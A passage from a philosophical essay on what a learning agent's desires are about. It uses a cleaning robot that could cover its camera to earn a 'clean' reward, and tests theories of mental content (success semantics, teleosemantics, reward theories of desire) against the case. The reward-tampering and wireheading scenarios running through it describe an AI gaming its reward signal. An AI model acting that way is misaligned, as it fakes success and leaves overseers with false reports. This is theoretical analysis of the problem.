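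Either repair could help with the unaware robot, if it uses its "clean" label for more than one purpose. Suppose crumbs jam its wheels, so when its battery is low, it plans a route to the dock across floors it has labelled "clean". Those trips succeed if there are no crumbs on the floor, whatever the sensor reads. If a cloth over the lens made the robot label a filthy floor "clean", it would get stuck. The drive to recharge therefore makes the label's content about the floor. When the robot sweeps because it expects sweeping to lead to "clean", the desire principle implies that it wants a clean floor.

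This argument works even if the drive to recharge is itself about a signal. Suppose the robot's only basic desire is for its battery gauge to read full. If the dock is the only way it knows to make that happen, its trips still depend on actual crumbs on the floor. A desire for something inside the robot can therefore help give it beliefs about the room. But the argument doesn't apply to a robot that uses its label only to decide when to sweep, and what that robot's drive is about stays undetermined.

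### Results that nobody wants

Chandler's second objection is to the desire principle itself. If true beliefs are enough for an action to bring about what the agent wants, they will sometimes be enough for it to bring about many other things too. When the robot sweeps, the floor becomes clean, the sensor reads clean, the motor hums and the battery loses charge. The robot presumably doesn't want all of these effects.

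Whyte's wording rules out some side effects, since it requires a result that would follow from *any* action the desire causes. If the robot sometimes uses a silent mop, humming is not part of what it wants. Every action uses some charge, though, so the principle still implies that the robot wants to run down its battery.

We can exclude the battery by adding a second requirement. On one theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who desires a thing is disposed to take whatever actions they believe are likely to bring it about. The robot knows that it could drain its battery by running its motor in the parking bay, but it shows no tendency to do so. Under both requirements, the abstaining robot's drive is for a clean floor, because it passes up a chance to get a clean reading without a clean floor, while the tampering robot takes that chance, so its drive is for a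 clean reading.

The added requirement doesn't help with the unaware robot, which knows of no way to get the reading without the floor, so either one could still be the side effect. The requirement rules out side effects that an agent can separate from its goal, but not those it has never thought of separating.

### Desires for one's own states

All of these repairs require a base of desires whose contents do not depend on beliefs. Shojaeenejad proposed immediate desires for experiences, such as a cherry-like taste. In a more recent version of the theory, these are "sensory inclinations", which include the urges involved in itches, hunger, thirst and pain. Whyte's original condition for basic desires determines what these desires are for, but this is always an internal state of the agent.

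That change removes both of Whyte's counterexamples without appealing to better perception. Imitation cherries supply a cherry-like taste, so they fulfil an inclination for that taste as well as satisfying it. And nobody can give a shopper the taste without her noticing, though they could slip cherries into her handbag unnoticed. She doesn't need to believe that she is having the taste, either. A baby or a vole can enjoy a taste, and become more likely to repeat whatever produced it, without forming any thought about its own experience. An adult may believe that she craves genuine cherries and then discover that imitations end the craving just as well. On this theory, she has learned that she was craving the taste all along.

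The theory thus accepts something like the signal verdict for the most basic motives, in people as well as machines. If the robot's nearest equivalent to a taste is its clean reading, its most basic drive is for that reading, and covering its camera fulfils that drive. This holds even if the reading also represents the floor as clean. Similarly, pain may represent damage to the body, but an inclination to be rid of pain is fulfilled when the pain stops, even if a painkiller stopped it and the damage remains.

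The internal state need not be a conscious experience like a taste. Milk delivered straight to a rat's stomach both reduces hunger and reinforces behaviour, so some state of the gut or blood might be one of the things that hunger is a desire for.

The next level consists of simple representations, whose contents are the conditions under which the agent's actions would fulfil its inclinations. Suppose someone with an inclination for a cherry-like taste picks something up and bites it. Her action depends on representing that there is an object in front of her, that it looks like a cherry, that things which look like cherries taste like them, and that the object is soft enough to chew. Any of these representations could be false. She could be hallucinating, or the object could be a cherry tomato or a painted rock. Although her inclination is for a state of her own, whether she fulfils it depends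 on what is in front of her, so her representations are about that.

The same process can then give contents to more complex states. A second-level motivation is for whatever the actions it causes would bring about if the first-level representations were true. Second-level representations get their contents from their role in fulfilling the motivations at both levels, and higher levels work the same way. For example, the robot's first-level representation of dirt in the corner would be true if the corner contained something that had to be removed before the sensor would read clean. A second-level motivation could be for the corner to be free of that thing.

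This explains how an agent with a purely internal base could have a desire about a floor, but not whether the desire would last once the agent found a shortcut. The robot might want the corner to be free of dirt only as a means to a clean reading, and then it would lose interest as soon as it found the cloth. Or the motivation might keep influencing the robot after the reading had turned clean. Both motivations could have the same content. They would differ in how firmly the robot keeps the aim once the aim no longer serves its most basic drive, and the theory of levels does not say what would make an agent keep it.

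### Real floors and perfect imitations

An old thought experiment shows the limits of the first level. Suppose surgeons remove someone's brain, keep it alive in a vat and connect it to a computer program. For every command the brain sends to its missing muscles, the program returns the sensations a body would have produced. Every connection between what the person tries to do and what satisfies her sensory inclinations stays the same.

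According to the theory, her first-level representations are not all false in the vat. Her representation of a cherry in front of her is now correct if the program will supply a cherry-like taste when she tries to pick the cherry up and bite it. At this level, nothing in her mind distinguishes a real cherry from a simulated one, so no first-level representation can be about that difference.

An engineer could do the same to the robot by connecting it to a perfect simulation of the office. When the robot sent a command to sweep the corner, the simulated dust would vanish and the simulated camera would show a clean floor. The robot's first-level representation of dirt in the corner would be correct whenever the simulation had dirt there.

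A cloth over the camera is a much cruder imitation. With the lens covered, the brush still picks up dust, the wheels still jam on crumbs, and driving across the room no longer changes the picture. A robot could notice any of these things without knowing anything about simulations. Caring about the difference between a clean floor and a covered camera therefore requires less of a robot than caring about the difference between an office and a perfect copy of one.

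To care about either difference, an agent must represent not only its experiences but also that some things cause others, and whether various experiences of its own have similar causes. In the cloth example, the robot must represent that a clean reading can come from a clean floor or from a covered lens. Defenders of success semantics have not yet worked out how it would explain such representations.

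To care about the difference, an agent must be disposed to choose the option with the right cause, even when another option is easier, as well as represent the difference. The tampering robot knows that its clean reading comes from a cloth, but it covers its camera anyway. The abstaining robot shows the required disposition when it sweeps for an hour with a cloth in reach.

But the abstaining robot may never have considered that a program could supply everything it senses. In that case, the simulation would be to it what the cloth is to the unaware robot. Every floor it has cleaned was both a real floor and a source of the right experiences, and nothing it has done favours one over the other. Even if its drive is for a clean floor and not merely a clean reading, there might be no answer to whether a perfectly simulated floor would satisfy that drive.

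## Content from the history of selection and training

The unaware robot's behaviour doesn't show whether its drive is for a clean floor or a clean reading, because the robot has never had to choose between them. Its history may be more informative. Training kept the drive because of something the drive did, and teleosemantic theories use this kind of history to explain what mental states are about.

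The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that these theories derive content from functions, and that most of them understand functions historically. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because we have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this didn't help our ancestors survive, so it is not a function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say it is failing.

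### What a desire is kept for

In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his 1993 book *Philosophical Naturalism*, David Papineau applies this idea to desires. A desire is for an effect if some selection process favoured that desire, or the ability to form desires of that type, because it produced that effect. Papineau also counts learning within one animal's life as selection, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar to get food.

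Papineau's theory gives success semantics the starting point it lacked. On this theory, history determines what desires are for, and Whyte's principle for beliefs can then determine what beliefs are about.

Papineau thinks this works better than defining desires by what quiets them or reinforces behaviour. Eating salted peanuts strengthens the desire for them, and failing to get grapes can end the desire for grapes. He also says years of successful trips to the corner shop for chocolate have not made him want to visit the shop for its own sake. The shop example is weaker against Whyte, who requires only that success make someone more disposed to go to the shop when they next want chocolate.

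On a historical theory, a drive can stop without getting what it was for. A punch quiets hunger but doesn't fulfil it, because punches play no part in explaining why animals get hungry. Likewise, a power cut stops the robot's drive without fulfilling it, because training did not keep the drive for its tendency to end in power cuts. A drive can also get what it was for and still continue, as when the shopper has cherries in her handbag without knowing it. The robot with the worn-out battery is no problem for the theory either, because a drive need not often get what it is for. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, yet fertilisation is still what they are for.

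Step 1 of the argument for the signal verdict, that a drive is about what would quiet it, is false on any theory of this kind. A defender of the verdict would instead have to show that clean readings, rather than clean floors, explain why training kept the drive.

A desire usually has a series of useful effects. Hunger leads an animal to move, eat, absorb nutrients, survive and have offspring, and all of these help to explain why animals get hungry. Papineau narrows these down by considering only a desire's "specific function", a notion he takes from Karen Neander. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce, at the level of analysis where it appears as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. If the blood carries no oxygen, the fault may be in the lungs. Likewise, thirst has fulfilled its specific function once water is in the body,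 even if the stomach then fails to absorb it.

By this standard, the case of the broken sensor supports the view that the drive is about the floor, because the sensor is at fault and the drive has worked properly. But by the same reasoning, the drive isn't at fault if the brush falls off and the floor stays dirty, so its function seems to shrink to sending the command to sweep. Thirst has the same problem, since a paralysed arm is not a failure of thirst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is disputed whether specific functions fully resolve the indeterminacy.

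Ruth Millikan's version is based on how a state's effects contributed to past success. In the summary Shea (2018) gives in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a desire-like state is for the output, specific to that state, that figures in the most direct "Normal explanation" of how the behaviour it prompts led to survival and reproduction. Millikan capitalises "Normal" to show that she means it in a historical sense. A Normal explanation describes what happened on the occasions that account for a mechanism's existence, however rare they were. If we replace survival and reproduction with training, the robot's Normal explanation is that it swept, the floor became clean, the sensor registered this, and the update made sweeping more likely. A robot that covers its camera gets the same reward by a route that played no part in this history.

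(Critics object that some desires have no such history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that John's desire combines concepts that got their contents from simpler beliefs and desires. The robot's drive has a history of its own, so it doesn't need this reply.)

### Functions that come from learning

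Shea's own theory is meant for states simpler than human beliefs and desires, which makes it a better fit for a cleaning robot. It relies on what Shea calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- Either someone designed the system to produce the outcome, or producing it in the past helped to stabilise the behaviour, through evolution, through learning from feedback or by keeping the organism alive.

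Shea illustrates this with a device that moves along a line and stops at a point determined by an internal setting. Suppose the setting changes at random until the device stops at a power source, and recharging then locks the setting. From then on, reaching the power source is one of the device's functions, and if electrical noise makes it stop somewhere else, it has failed. Before the setting locked, there was no place where the device was supposed to stop.

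Unlike Whyte, Shea counts only outcomes that have reinforced behaviour, not those that *would*. Too many outcomes would reinforce behaviour in some circumstance or other, and an effect that has not happened yet cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now. Covering the camera would have earned the signal-quieted robot a reward at any time, which was enough to cause a problem under Whyte's condition. But if the robot never covered its camera during training, covering it contributed nothing to the drive's history, so Shea does not count it.

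Shea also distinguishes between an outcome and the feedback that stabilises it. A rat in a water maze has to swim until it finds a platform hidden below the surface, and it learns to get there sooner. Its learned behaviour has the function of reaching the platform, although the feedback is the unpleasantness of not having reached it. The robot's drive could similarly have the function of getting the floor clean, with the reading as mere feedback.

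Another of Shea's examples suggests the opposite. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help explain why it keeps reaching, but only getting the grape does so *directly*. In the robot, the clean reading acts on the learning program more directly than the clean floor does. Shea's definition therefore doesn't settle whether the function is to produce the clean reading or the clean floor, so we have to look more closely at what training responded to.

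### What training responded to

Suppose the robot trained for 1,000 evenings, and on every one the sensor read clean if and only if the floor was clean. We cannot tell the two conditions apart by counting cases. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection also cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that such properties can still have different effects. Even if every small black thing in a frog's pond were a fly, frogs would have survived because their food was nutritious, not because it was small and black.

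This reply seems at first to support the view that the robot's drive is about the reading. The robot's update has a term for the reward that the reading produces but none for the floor, so the floor affects what the robot learns only through the reading.

But we also want to know why training kept *sweeping*. Early on, the robot presumably tried other things, such as spinning on the spot or driving along the walls. Any of these would have earned a 1 if the sensor had then read clean, but only sweeping reliably led to clean readings, because it removed the dirt. If we leave the floor out of the explanation, we can say that sweeping led to clean readings, but not why sweeping worked and spinning didn't.

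Natural selection has the same structure as the robot's training. A trait spreads only if its bearers leave more offspring, so the pumping of an animal's heart affects how common its genes become only through the number of offspring it has. We still say that hearts are for pumping blood, not for producing offspring. Likewise, the floor could have mattered to the drive's function even though the robot's update responded only to the reading.

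It doesn't show that the reading was irrelevant either. Neander imagined a population of antelopes in which a new shape of haemoglobin increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelopes graze on higher ground, which improved their diet and so their health and their chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the new shape for this entire series of effects. By the same reasoning, training kept the robot's drive because it made the floor clean *and thereby* made the sensor read clean. Covering the camera then produces the last effect in the series, the clean reading, without the clean floor that used to cause it.

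This is the most reasonable conclusion for a robot that never tampered during training. It only partly supports the view that the drive is about the outcome, because the reading remains part of what the drive is for. But the opposing view requires the drive to be about the signal and not about the outcome, and nothing in this history excludes the state of the floor from what the drive is about.

The designers' choice of sensor is further reason to think that the robot's drive is about the floor. They could have rewarded the robot for anything a camera can detect, and they picked a dirt sensor because its readings tend to match the state of the floor. The sensor's function is therefore to track clean floors, and the robot's is to produce them. Shea accepts functions that come from design but does not use them to explain where content originally comes from, because they depend on what the designers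 already had in mind. A function of this kind can also have little to do with the thing that has it. In one of Shea's examples, people use a glow worm as a light-sensitive switch that turns on the heating when it gets dark. This gives the glow worm a function involving the heating, but it would be strange to say that it wants the room to be warm.

Testing can connect the floor to the robot's history more closely. Suppose the engineers train 20 robots, inspect the floors themselves, and copy the software of the three that cleaned best. Clean floors then help explain why that software is running in the office. This is selection in Papineau's sense, and we can describe it without mentioning the engineers' intentions. A similar problem remains, though, because the engineers judge floors by eye and might pass a robot that swept the dirt under a rug. A defender of the signal verdict could then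 say that the drive is for floors that *look* clean to engineers. That is still very different from a drive for a clean reading, since a cloth over the robot's camera would not fool anyone who looked at the floor.

### The frog and the black dot

Philosophers have mostly used frogs to debate which link in a causal chain a signal is about. When something small and dark moves past a frog, a cell in its eye fires and its tongue shoots out. The object is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a black pellet on a wire. Is the cell's firing about flies, food, or small dark moving things?

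Millikan argues that the frog's signal represents food. She considers the mechanism that uses the signal to catch prey. Its function is to feed the frog, and in the past it succeeded only when there was food where the tongue landed. The signal is therefore false when the frog snaps at an inedible pellet.

Neander holds that the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving. She argues that selection can favour a response only to things that affect the mechanism producing the signal, and a frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. On her theory, a healthy frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet, but a brain-damaged frog does make a mistake when it snaps at an experimenter's hand.

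Papineau used to think that signals in an animal without beliefs and desires had no determinate content, but his 2016 account covers such animals. On that account, a signal is about whatever condition ensures that the resulting behaviour achieves the specific function of the system that uses the signal. For example, if that system's specific function is to get food into a frog, the signal is about something the tongue can turn into a mouthful of food, whether or not the frog digests it.

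The frog's signal starts its behaviour, so the closest parallel in the robot is the "dirty" reading that starts it sweeping. On Neander's approach, the reading is about dark specks on the floor, and it is accurate even if the specks are painted on. On Millikan's, it is about dirt, because removing dirt helped sweeping succeed in the past, so a reading triggered by a painted speck is false. On Papineau's, it is about whatever lets sweeping do the drive's most immediate job, presumably loose dirt within reach of the brush.

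None of the three locates the content in the eye or the camera. Neander's explicit reason is that the frog's visual system responds to light *in order to* respond to objects, and not the other way round, so the signal is about the objects. Similarly, the robot's camera responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to specks on the floor. The "clean" reading is therefore false on Neander's theory when a cloth covers the lens, even though her theory allows the frog the fewest mistakes.

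But the robot's history differs from the frog's. Frogs that swallowed pellets got no nourishment from them, so the difference between food and pellets affected which frogs survived. If a cloth had covered the robot's lens during training, the robot would still have received its full reward. So there is a stronger case that the frog's signal is about food than that the robot's drive is about the floor, unless someone inspected the floors during training.

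### When training rewards tampering

In the example so far, the robot never covered its camera during training. Now suppose it discovers the cloth halfway through training and earns a reward of 1 for covering the camera with it. Rats that press a lever for brain stimulation are a similar case. Shea points out that pressing does nothing for a rat's survival and is bad for it in evolutionary terms, but gains a new function through learning. Covering the camera would likewise gain the function of producing a clean reading.

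Whether this changes what the *drive* is for depends on what causes the new behaviour. If some other internal state makes the robot reach for the cloth, the robot has acquired a second drive, and what the first is for has not changed. But suppose the same drive causes both behaviours, and that over the last 100 rewarded evenings it led the robot to sweep on 60 and to cover the camera on 40. The floor was clean after only the 60 evenings of sweeping, so clean floors cannot explain why the other 40 strengthened the drive's influence. The only result common to all 100 is the clean reading, so the signal verdict now looks right for this robot.

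Many teleosemanticists also give priority to recent history. Emus' wings are no longer for flying, although their ancestors' wings were. If the robot eventually stops sweeping, clean floors will no longer help keep the drive going, and producing them will no longer be part of its function.

So the same act can change from a failure into a success. When the robot first covers its camera, it fails by the standard of its history, which consists entirely of clean floors. After it has done this on a hundred evenings, covering the camera is what the drive is for. The change need not happen on a particular evening, because Shea allows that behaviour can be more or less stabilised. People's desires change in much the same way, which is a reply to the objection that, on this view, an agent can turn any mistake into a success by repeating it often enough. Someone who starts smoking to fit in, and years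 later smokes alone, has acquired a desire for cigarettes, but this doesn't show that they wanted cigarettes at the start. Similarly, rewarded tampering can make a drive be about its signal without showing that it was about the signal all along.

### Goals, and what happens when learning stops

A part of a system can have a function without the system having any goals. A heart, for example, has a function but doesn't pursue anything. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning can give a whole system goals, and that supervised learning, in which a system receives the correct answer for each input, cannot.

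Butlin starts from Dretske's view that a system acts when it has learned to produce an output in response to an internal state, partly because that state is correlated with something in its environment. AlexNet, a program that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, meets this condition. It learned to output "panda" partly because certain internal patterns of activity are correlated with pictures of pandas. But AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its outputs have no effect on which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to produce an output for the sake of what follows.

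A reinforcement learner can. Butlin's main example is a program that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from taking an action *a* in a state *s*. After each action, the method adjusts its estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) in the direction of

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *γ* is a number that discounts later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. For example, suppose the robot has to fetch its brush, which earns nothing, before it can sweep, which earns 1 and ends the evening. With *γ* = 0.9, and with each estimate moving half of the way indicated by the formula, the first three evenings go like this:

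| Evening | Value of fetching the brush | Value of sweeping |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

Fetching the brush earns no reward itself, but its value rises because it leads to sweeping. According to Butlin, a system is an agent with goals if learning has shaped its outputs in this way, using information about how they affect later inputs to get more of a certain kind of feedback. Butlin excludes programs that only learn which option earns the most reward when their choices do not change the situation they face next, so the simpler robot that treated a whole evening as one step probably has no goals.

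On Butlin's account, a robot that does have goals succeeds by getting more reward over time, and covering the camera achieves this very well. This does not by itself imply the signal verdict, because the account is about when a *system* counts as pursuing a goal, not what its internal states represent. Butlin also says that the account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. The robot's parts can still have their own functions, which depend on the effects for which training kept them. Its cleaning drive could have the function of getting the floor clean while the robot as a whole has the goal of getting reward, much as a heart pumps blood in an animal that is looking for a mate. Covering the camera would then achieve the robot's goal without fulfilling the drive's function.

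Engineers often switch learning off once a system performs well enough. On Butlin's account, the system remains an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Whyte's theory has difficulty with this case. If nothing can make a robot more disposed to repeat its behaviour, nothing meets his condition for a basic desire, so the robot would lose its desires when the engineers switched off its learning. On a historical theory, the drive is still for whatever effect led training to preserve it. Covering the camera afterwards cannot change what the drive is for, since the robot no longer learns from the result.

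One objection to relying on history is that two identical machines could then want different things. Butlin accepts that a program trained by supervised learning to copy an agent's every move would not itself be an agent. Donald Davidson imagined a more extreme case, in which a chance collision of particles produces an exact duplicate of him. On most teleosemantic theories, this "Swampman" would have no beliefs or desires, which many people find incredible. Some defenders reply that intuitions about such cases are unreliable, noting that people could once imagine water that was not H₂O. Shea accepts that a duplicate would have no contents at first, but adds that it would soon acquire some by learning from its surroundings. A duplicate robot with its learning switched off could not do so. Ordinary copies of a robot's software do not raise this problem, because engineers deliberately copy them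 from a trained program.

### Which mistakes a robot can correct

Buckner (2021), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, looks for content in an agent's future instead of its past. On this theory, a representation is about whatever it would probably come to track better if the agent's own error correction revised it. For example, an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck and expects it to quack. When it doesn't, the animal starts giving more weight to quacking and less to shape. Corrections like this make its representation track ducks better, so the representation was already about ducks when the decoy fooled the animal.

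The frog has no such ability. On Buckner's view, if it keeps snapping at pellets however often they turn out not to be food, its signal doesn't have this kind of content at all.

Buckner's theory covers representations that help an agent predict what it will sense, so it applies more naturally to the robot's label "clean" than to its drive. If the robot learns only from reward, it can correct a wrong prediction about its reward, but it cannot discover that it labelled a dirty floor "clean", so by Buckner's standard it can be fooled indefinitely.

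An engineer could notice the cloth and enter a reward of 0 by hand, and the robot would then learn to leave its camera alone. But then the engineer, not the robot, has detected the mistake. Buckner excludes learning that depends on an outsider to supply the right answer, because the outsider would be providing what a theory of content is supposed to explain.

The result is different for a robot that also predicts what its other senses will report. When it labels the floor "clean", it predicts that the brush will stay empty and that the camera picture will change as it drives. A cloth over the lens makes both predictions fail. The robot can discover both mistakes without help and correct them by relying more on the brush. Those corrections bring the label closer to tracking the floor, so on Buckner's theory the label is already about the floor. Whether the drive is also about the floor depends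 on whether the corrected label turns it off, as in the belief-quieted robot, or the raw reading still does.

Buckner's forward-looking theory counts only the corrections that an agent's existing learning mechanism is likely to make in its actual environment, which helps answer Shea's complaint that too many things *could* happen. A robot that covers its camera and parks immediately never receives the evidence that would correct it, because its brush never turns. Its label can still be about the floor, because on this theory what the label is about depends only on which way it would change *if* it changed. The robot can therefore be wrong about the floor for as long as it stays parked.

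## Reward as evidence about what the agent wants

A cleaning robot can learn about the floor by checking its label "clean" against its brush, without the label being about the brush. Some philosophers think that a reward signal can similarly teach an agent what to pursue without being what the agent pursues. If they are right, the fact that the robot learns only from its sensor reading doesn't show that it wants the reading.

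### Desires as what drives learning

In an early version of this idea, Schroeder held that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes the fuller theory that Schroeder developed with Nomy Arpaly. They hold that to want something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and that a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back as his partner approaches, and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to repeat the step, and the smile, or the approval behind it, is something he wants.

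Juan still wants approval while he is asleep, because his desire is a lasting arrangement in his brain that would set off a learning signal if he represented approval. The theory also explains why a man who compulsively turns on radios need not want them on, since hearing one come on may not set off that signal.

The learning signal makes Juan's state a desire, but it doesn't determine what the desire is for. The desire is for approval because the state represents approval. Schroeder holds that people can desire exactly the things they can perceive or believe, because the same capacities supply the contents of perception, belief and desire.

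Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory explains what makes a state a desire, but it relies on a separate theory of representation for the desire's content. What the robot wants therefore depends on what its sensor reading represents. Millikan's, Neander's and Papineau's theories all connect the reading with the floor, so combining any of them with the reward theory implies that even the signal-quieted robot wants a clean floor.

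Their theory also fits brains better than machines. Animals have no designer to choose their rewards, as Haas (2023) points out in *The Evaluative Mind*. They get sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and have to work out for themselves what these are worth. If the robot's reward came from a ceiling camera that it never used, no representation inside the robot would drive its learning, so the theory would imply that it had no desires, however much it learned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory also implies that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way.

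### Expected and received reward

Arpaly and Schroeder describe the reward system as tracking how much reward the animal is receiving and how much it expected. The learning signal is the difference between the two, like *r* − *V* in the robot's update rule. Arpaly and Schroeder connect desires with received reward, while Pober argues for connecting them with expected reward.

Two examples motivate the change. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries some out of politeness and loves them. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one as an adult, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and he finds it far too sweet. If desires match received reward, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the Milky Way. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge had always wanted food that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober grants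 that they could say this but thinks it gets the characters' actual desires wrong.

The main argument is that a desire has to move someone to act before they get what they want, while received reward changes only when the reward arrives. Expected reward can change earlier, as soon as a cue signals that the reward is coming. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice for pressing the correct lever when a light came on. At first, their dopamine neurons responded to the juice. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons responded to the light instead of the juice.

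On Pober's theory, to desire something is for the reward system to expect it to be rewarding. Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this view because predictions can be true or false and desires cannot. Pober replies that someone who wants it to be sunny in Boston tomorrow and someone who believes it will be sunny represent the same thing, which tomorrow's weather will either match or not. The difference is that if the weather doesn't match, the believer should change their mind, while the person with the desire should change the weather if they have a machine that can do it.

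On this theory, a robot that predicts the results of its actions acquires a desire to tamper only after tampering has been rewarded. Before it has covered its camera, the robot expects no reward from a cloth and so has no desire to use one. After it has been rewarded for covering the camera on a few evenings, it predicts reward when it sees a cloth and has a new desire, as Marge has after dinner. Incentive learning in rats fits the same pattern, since rats often have to taste a food while hungry before they will work harder for it. The theory also gives the right result for the broken sensor, because the robot can get the clean floor it wanted even though its prediction of reward turns out false.

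However, Pober distinguishes directly rewarding things from the cues that predict them, and holds that we desire only the directly rewarding things. The light is a cue for the juice, and even the sight of the juice is a cue for drinking it. By that standard, a clean floor looks like another cue, and the robot's clean reading looks like the directly rewarding thing. But drinking has effects on the tongue, then in the gut and the blood, and Pober's theory doesn't specify which of these is directly rewarding. Unless a theory of representation settles this, the object of desire can keep being moved further inward, which is the problem that undermined Russell's theory.

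### Evidentialism about reward

De Font-Reaulx starts from a conflict between two roles that reward is supposed to play. Reward updates the mind, so it has to be simple enough for an inborn mechanism to produce. It also has to be what the agent is ultimately trying to get. In standard reinforcement learning, one number plays both roles, but it is hard to find anything in people that could play both.

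One candidate for the human reward signal is the signals that food, sex and injury trigger from birth. People could learn from these signals. But if the signals were also the target, science and love would only be ways of getting more of them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. People regard similar behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling, as a problem, and can resist it when they reflect. The other candidate is success in reaching acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. But people presumably learn these goals, and that learning needs a target of its own, which the goals were supposed to provide.

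De Font-Reaulx's solution is to distinguish what the agent learns from and what it wants. The agent learns from reward signals, which supply evidence about a quantity called *basic value*, and basic value is what the agent wants. The analogy is with depth perception. An object causes a signal on the retina, and the mind uses that signal to represent the object's distance, not the retina.

The formal version adds a hidden parameter, *θ*, to the usual model. It fixes a function *u*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the basic value of taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s*′. The agent never sees *θ*. After each step, it receives an observation *o*, which has probability *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*, *s*′, *θ*). The agent assigns a probability to each candidate for *θ* and revises it by Bayes' rule:

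new probability of *θ* ∝ old probability of *θ* × *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*, *s*′, *θ*)

It then estimates the long-run value of its options by averaging over the candidates. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the observation is the basic value.

Suppose the cleaning robot considers only two candidates. The floor candidate assigns an evening a basic value of 1 if the floor ends up clean and 0 otherwise. The signal candidate assigns it 1 if the sensor reads clean and 0 otherwise. The robot starts out 90% confident in the floor candidate. Then, on two evenings, a draught blows a cloth over the lens. Each time, the robot receives a reward of 1, although its brush shows that the floor is still dirty.

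The robot's conclusion should depend on what it believes about the signal. A trusting robot believes that, if the floor is what matters, a dirty floor produces a reward of 1 only through a glitch, with a probability of 0.05. An informed robot knows that a cloth always produces a reward of 1, whether or not the floor is what matters.

| | Trusting robot | Informed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this reward on the floor candidate | 0.05 | 1 |
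| Probability of this reward on the signal candidate | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence in the floor candidate after one evening | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Confidence in the floor candidate after two evenings | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The informed robot treats the reward as people treat an optical illusion whose cause they know, so de Font-Reaulx thinks a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead. Covering its own lens would only create misleading evidence about what it was trying to achieve.

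With the same scores as before, sweeping is worth 0.7 on either candidate, while covering the camera is worth 0.9 on the signal candidate and −0.1 on the floor candidate. For the informed robot, covering the camera is worth 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, so it sweeps. It would cover the camera only if it were more than 80% confident in the signal candidate. The trusting robot's confidence passes 80% on the second evening.

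### Honest and dishonest signals

An agent doesn't have to use Bayes' rule to learn basic value. It can feed the observation into an ordinary update rule as if it were the reward. De Font-Reaulx gives a condition under which the estimates still converge on the right values, assuming that the agent keeps a separate entry for each state:

average of *o*, given *s*, *a* and *s*′ = *u*_θ\*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

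Here *θ*\* is the true value of the parameter. The signal may be noisy, as long as the errors cancel out. A sensor that returned 0.8 and 1.2 equally often for a floor worth 1 would meet the condition.

The condition fails if the signal is systematically misleading. In de Font-Reaulx's example, the agent's real target is healthy eating but its signal responds to sugar. Suppose vegetables have a basic value of 0.8 and produce a signal of 0.3, while sweets have a basic value of 0.1 and produce a signal of 1. More experience would only make the agent more certain that sweets are better.

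A covered camera breaks the condition in the same way. If the robot's target is a clean floor, the cloth gives it a signal of 1 for an evening worth 0. The update rule ignores where a signal came from, so the robot learns to cover its camera, as the signal-quieted robot did. An agent could therefore have either convergence or immunity to wireheading without the other. The convergence result covers a simple learner with accurate signals, while the immunity applies to an agent that reasons about the source of its signals.

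People seem to do some of both. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, without tasting it. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people refusing addictive drugs that their reward systems would favour. Olds's rats, which pressed for current until they could not go on, behaved more like the simple learner.

It is harder to say what makes a signal misleading. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. For example, Kurt optimises for holiness, and we could explain everything he does even if nothing is holy. Whether anything makes his value representations accurate is a separate question.

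That is a reasonable way to avoid a dispute about whether values are real, but the reply to wireheading needs an answer to the further question, because evidence can mislead only if there is a fact to be misled about. In the sugar case, de Font-Reaulx stipulates that healthy eating is the target. But if an actual creature's signals had always followed sugar, someone could say that sugar was the target and the signals were accurate. Evidentialism explains how an agent with a given target should treat its reward, but not why the agent has that target.

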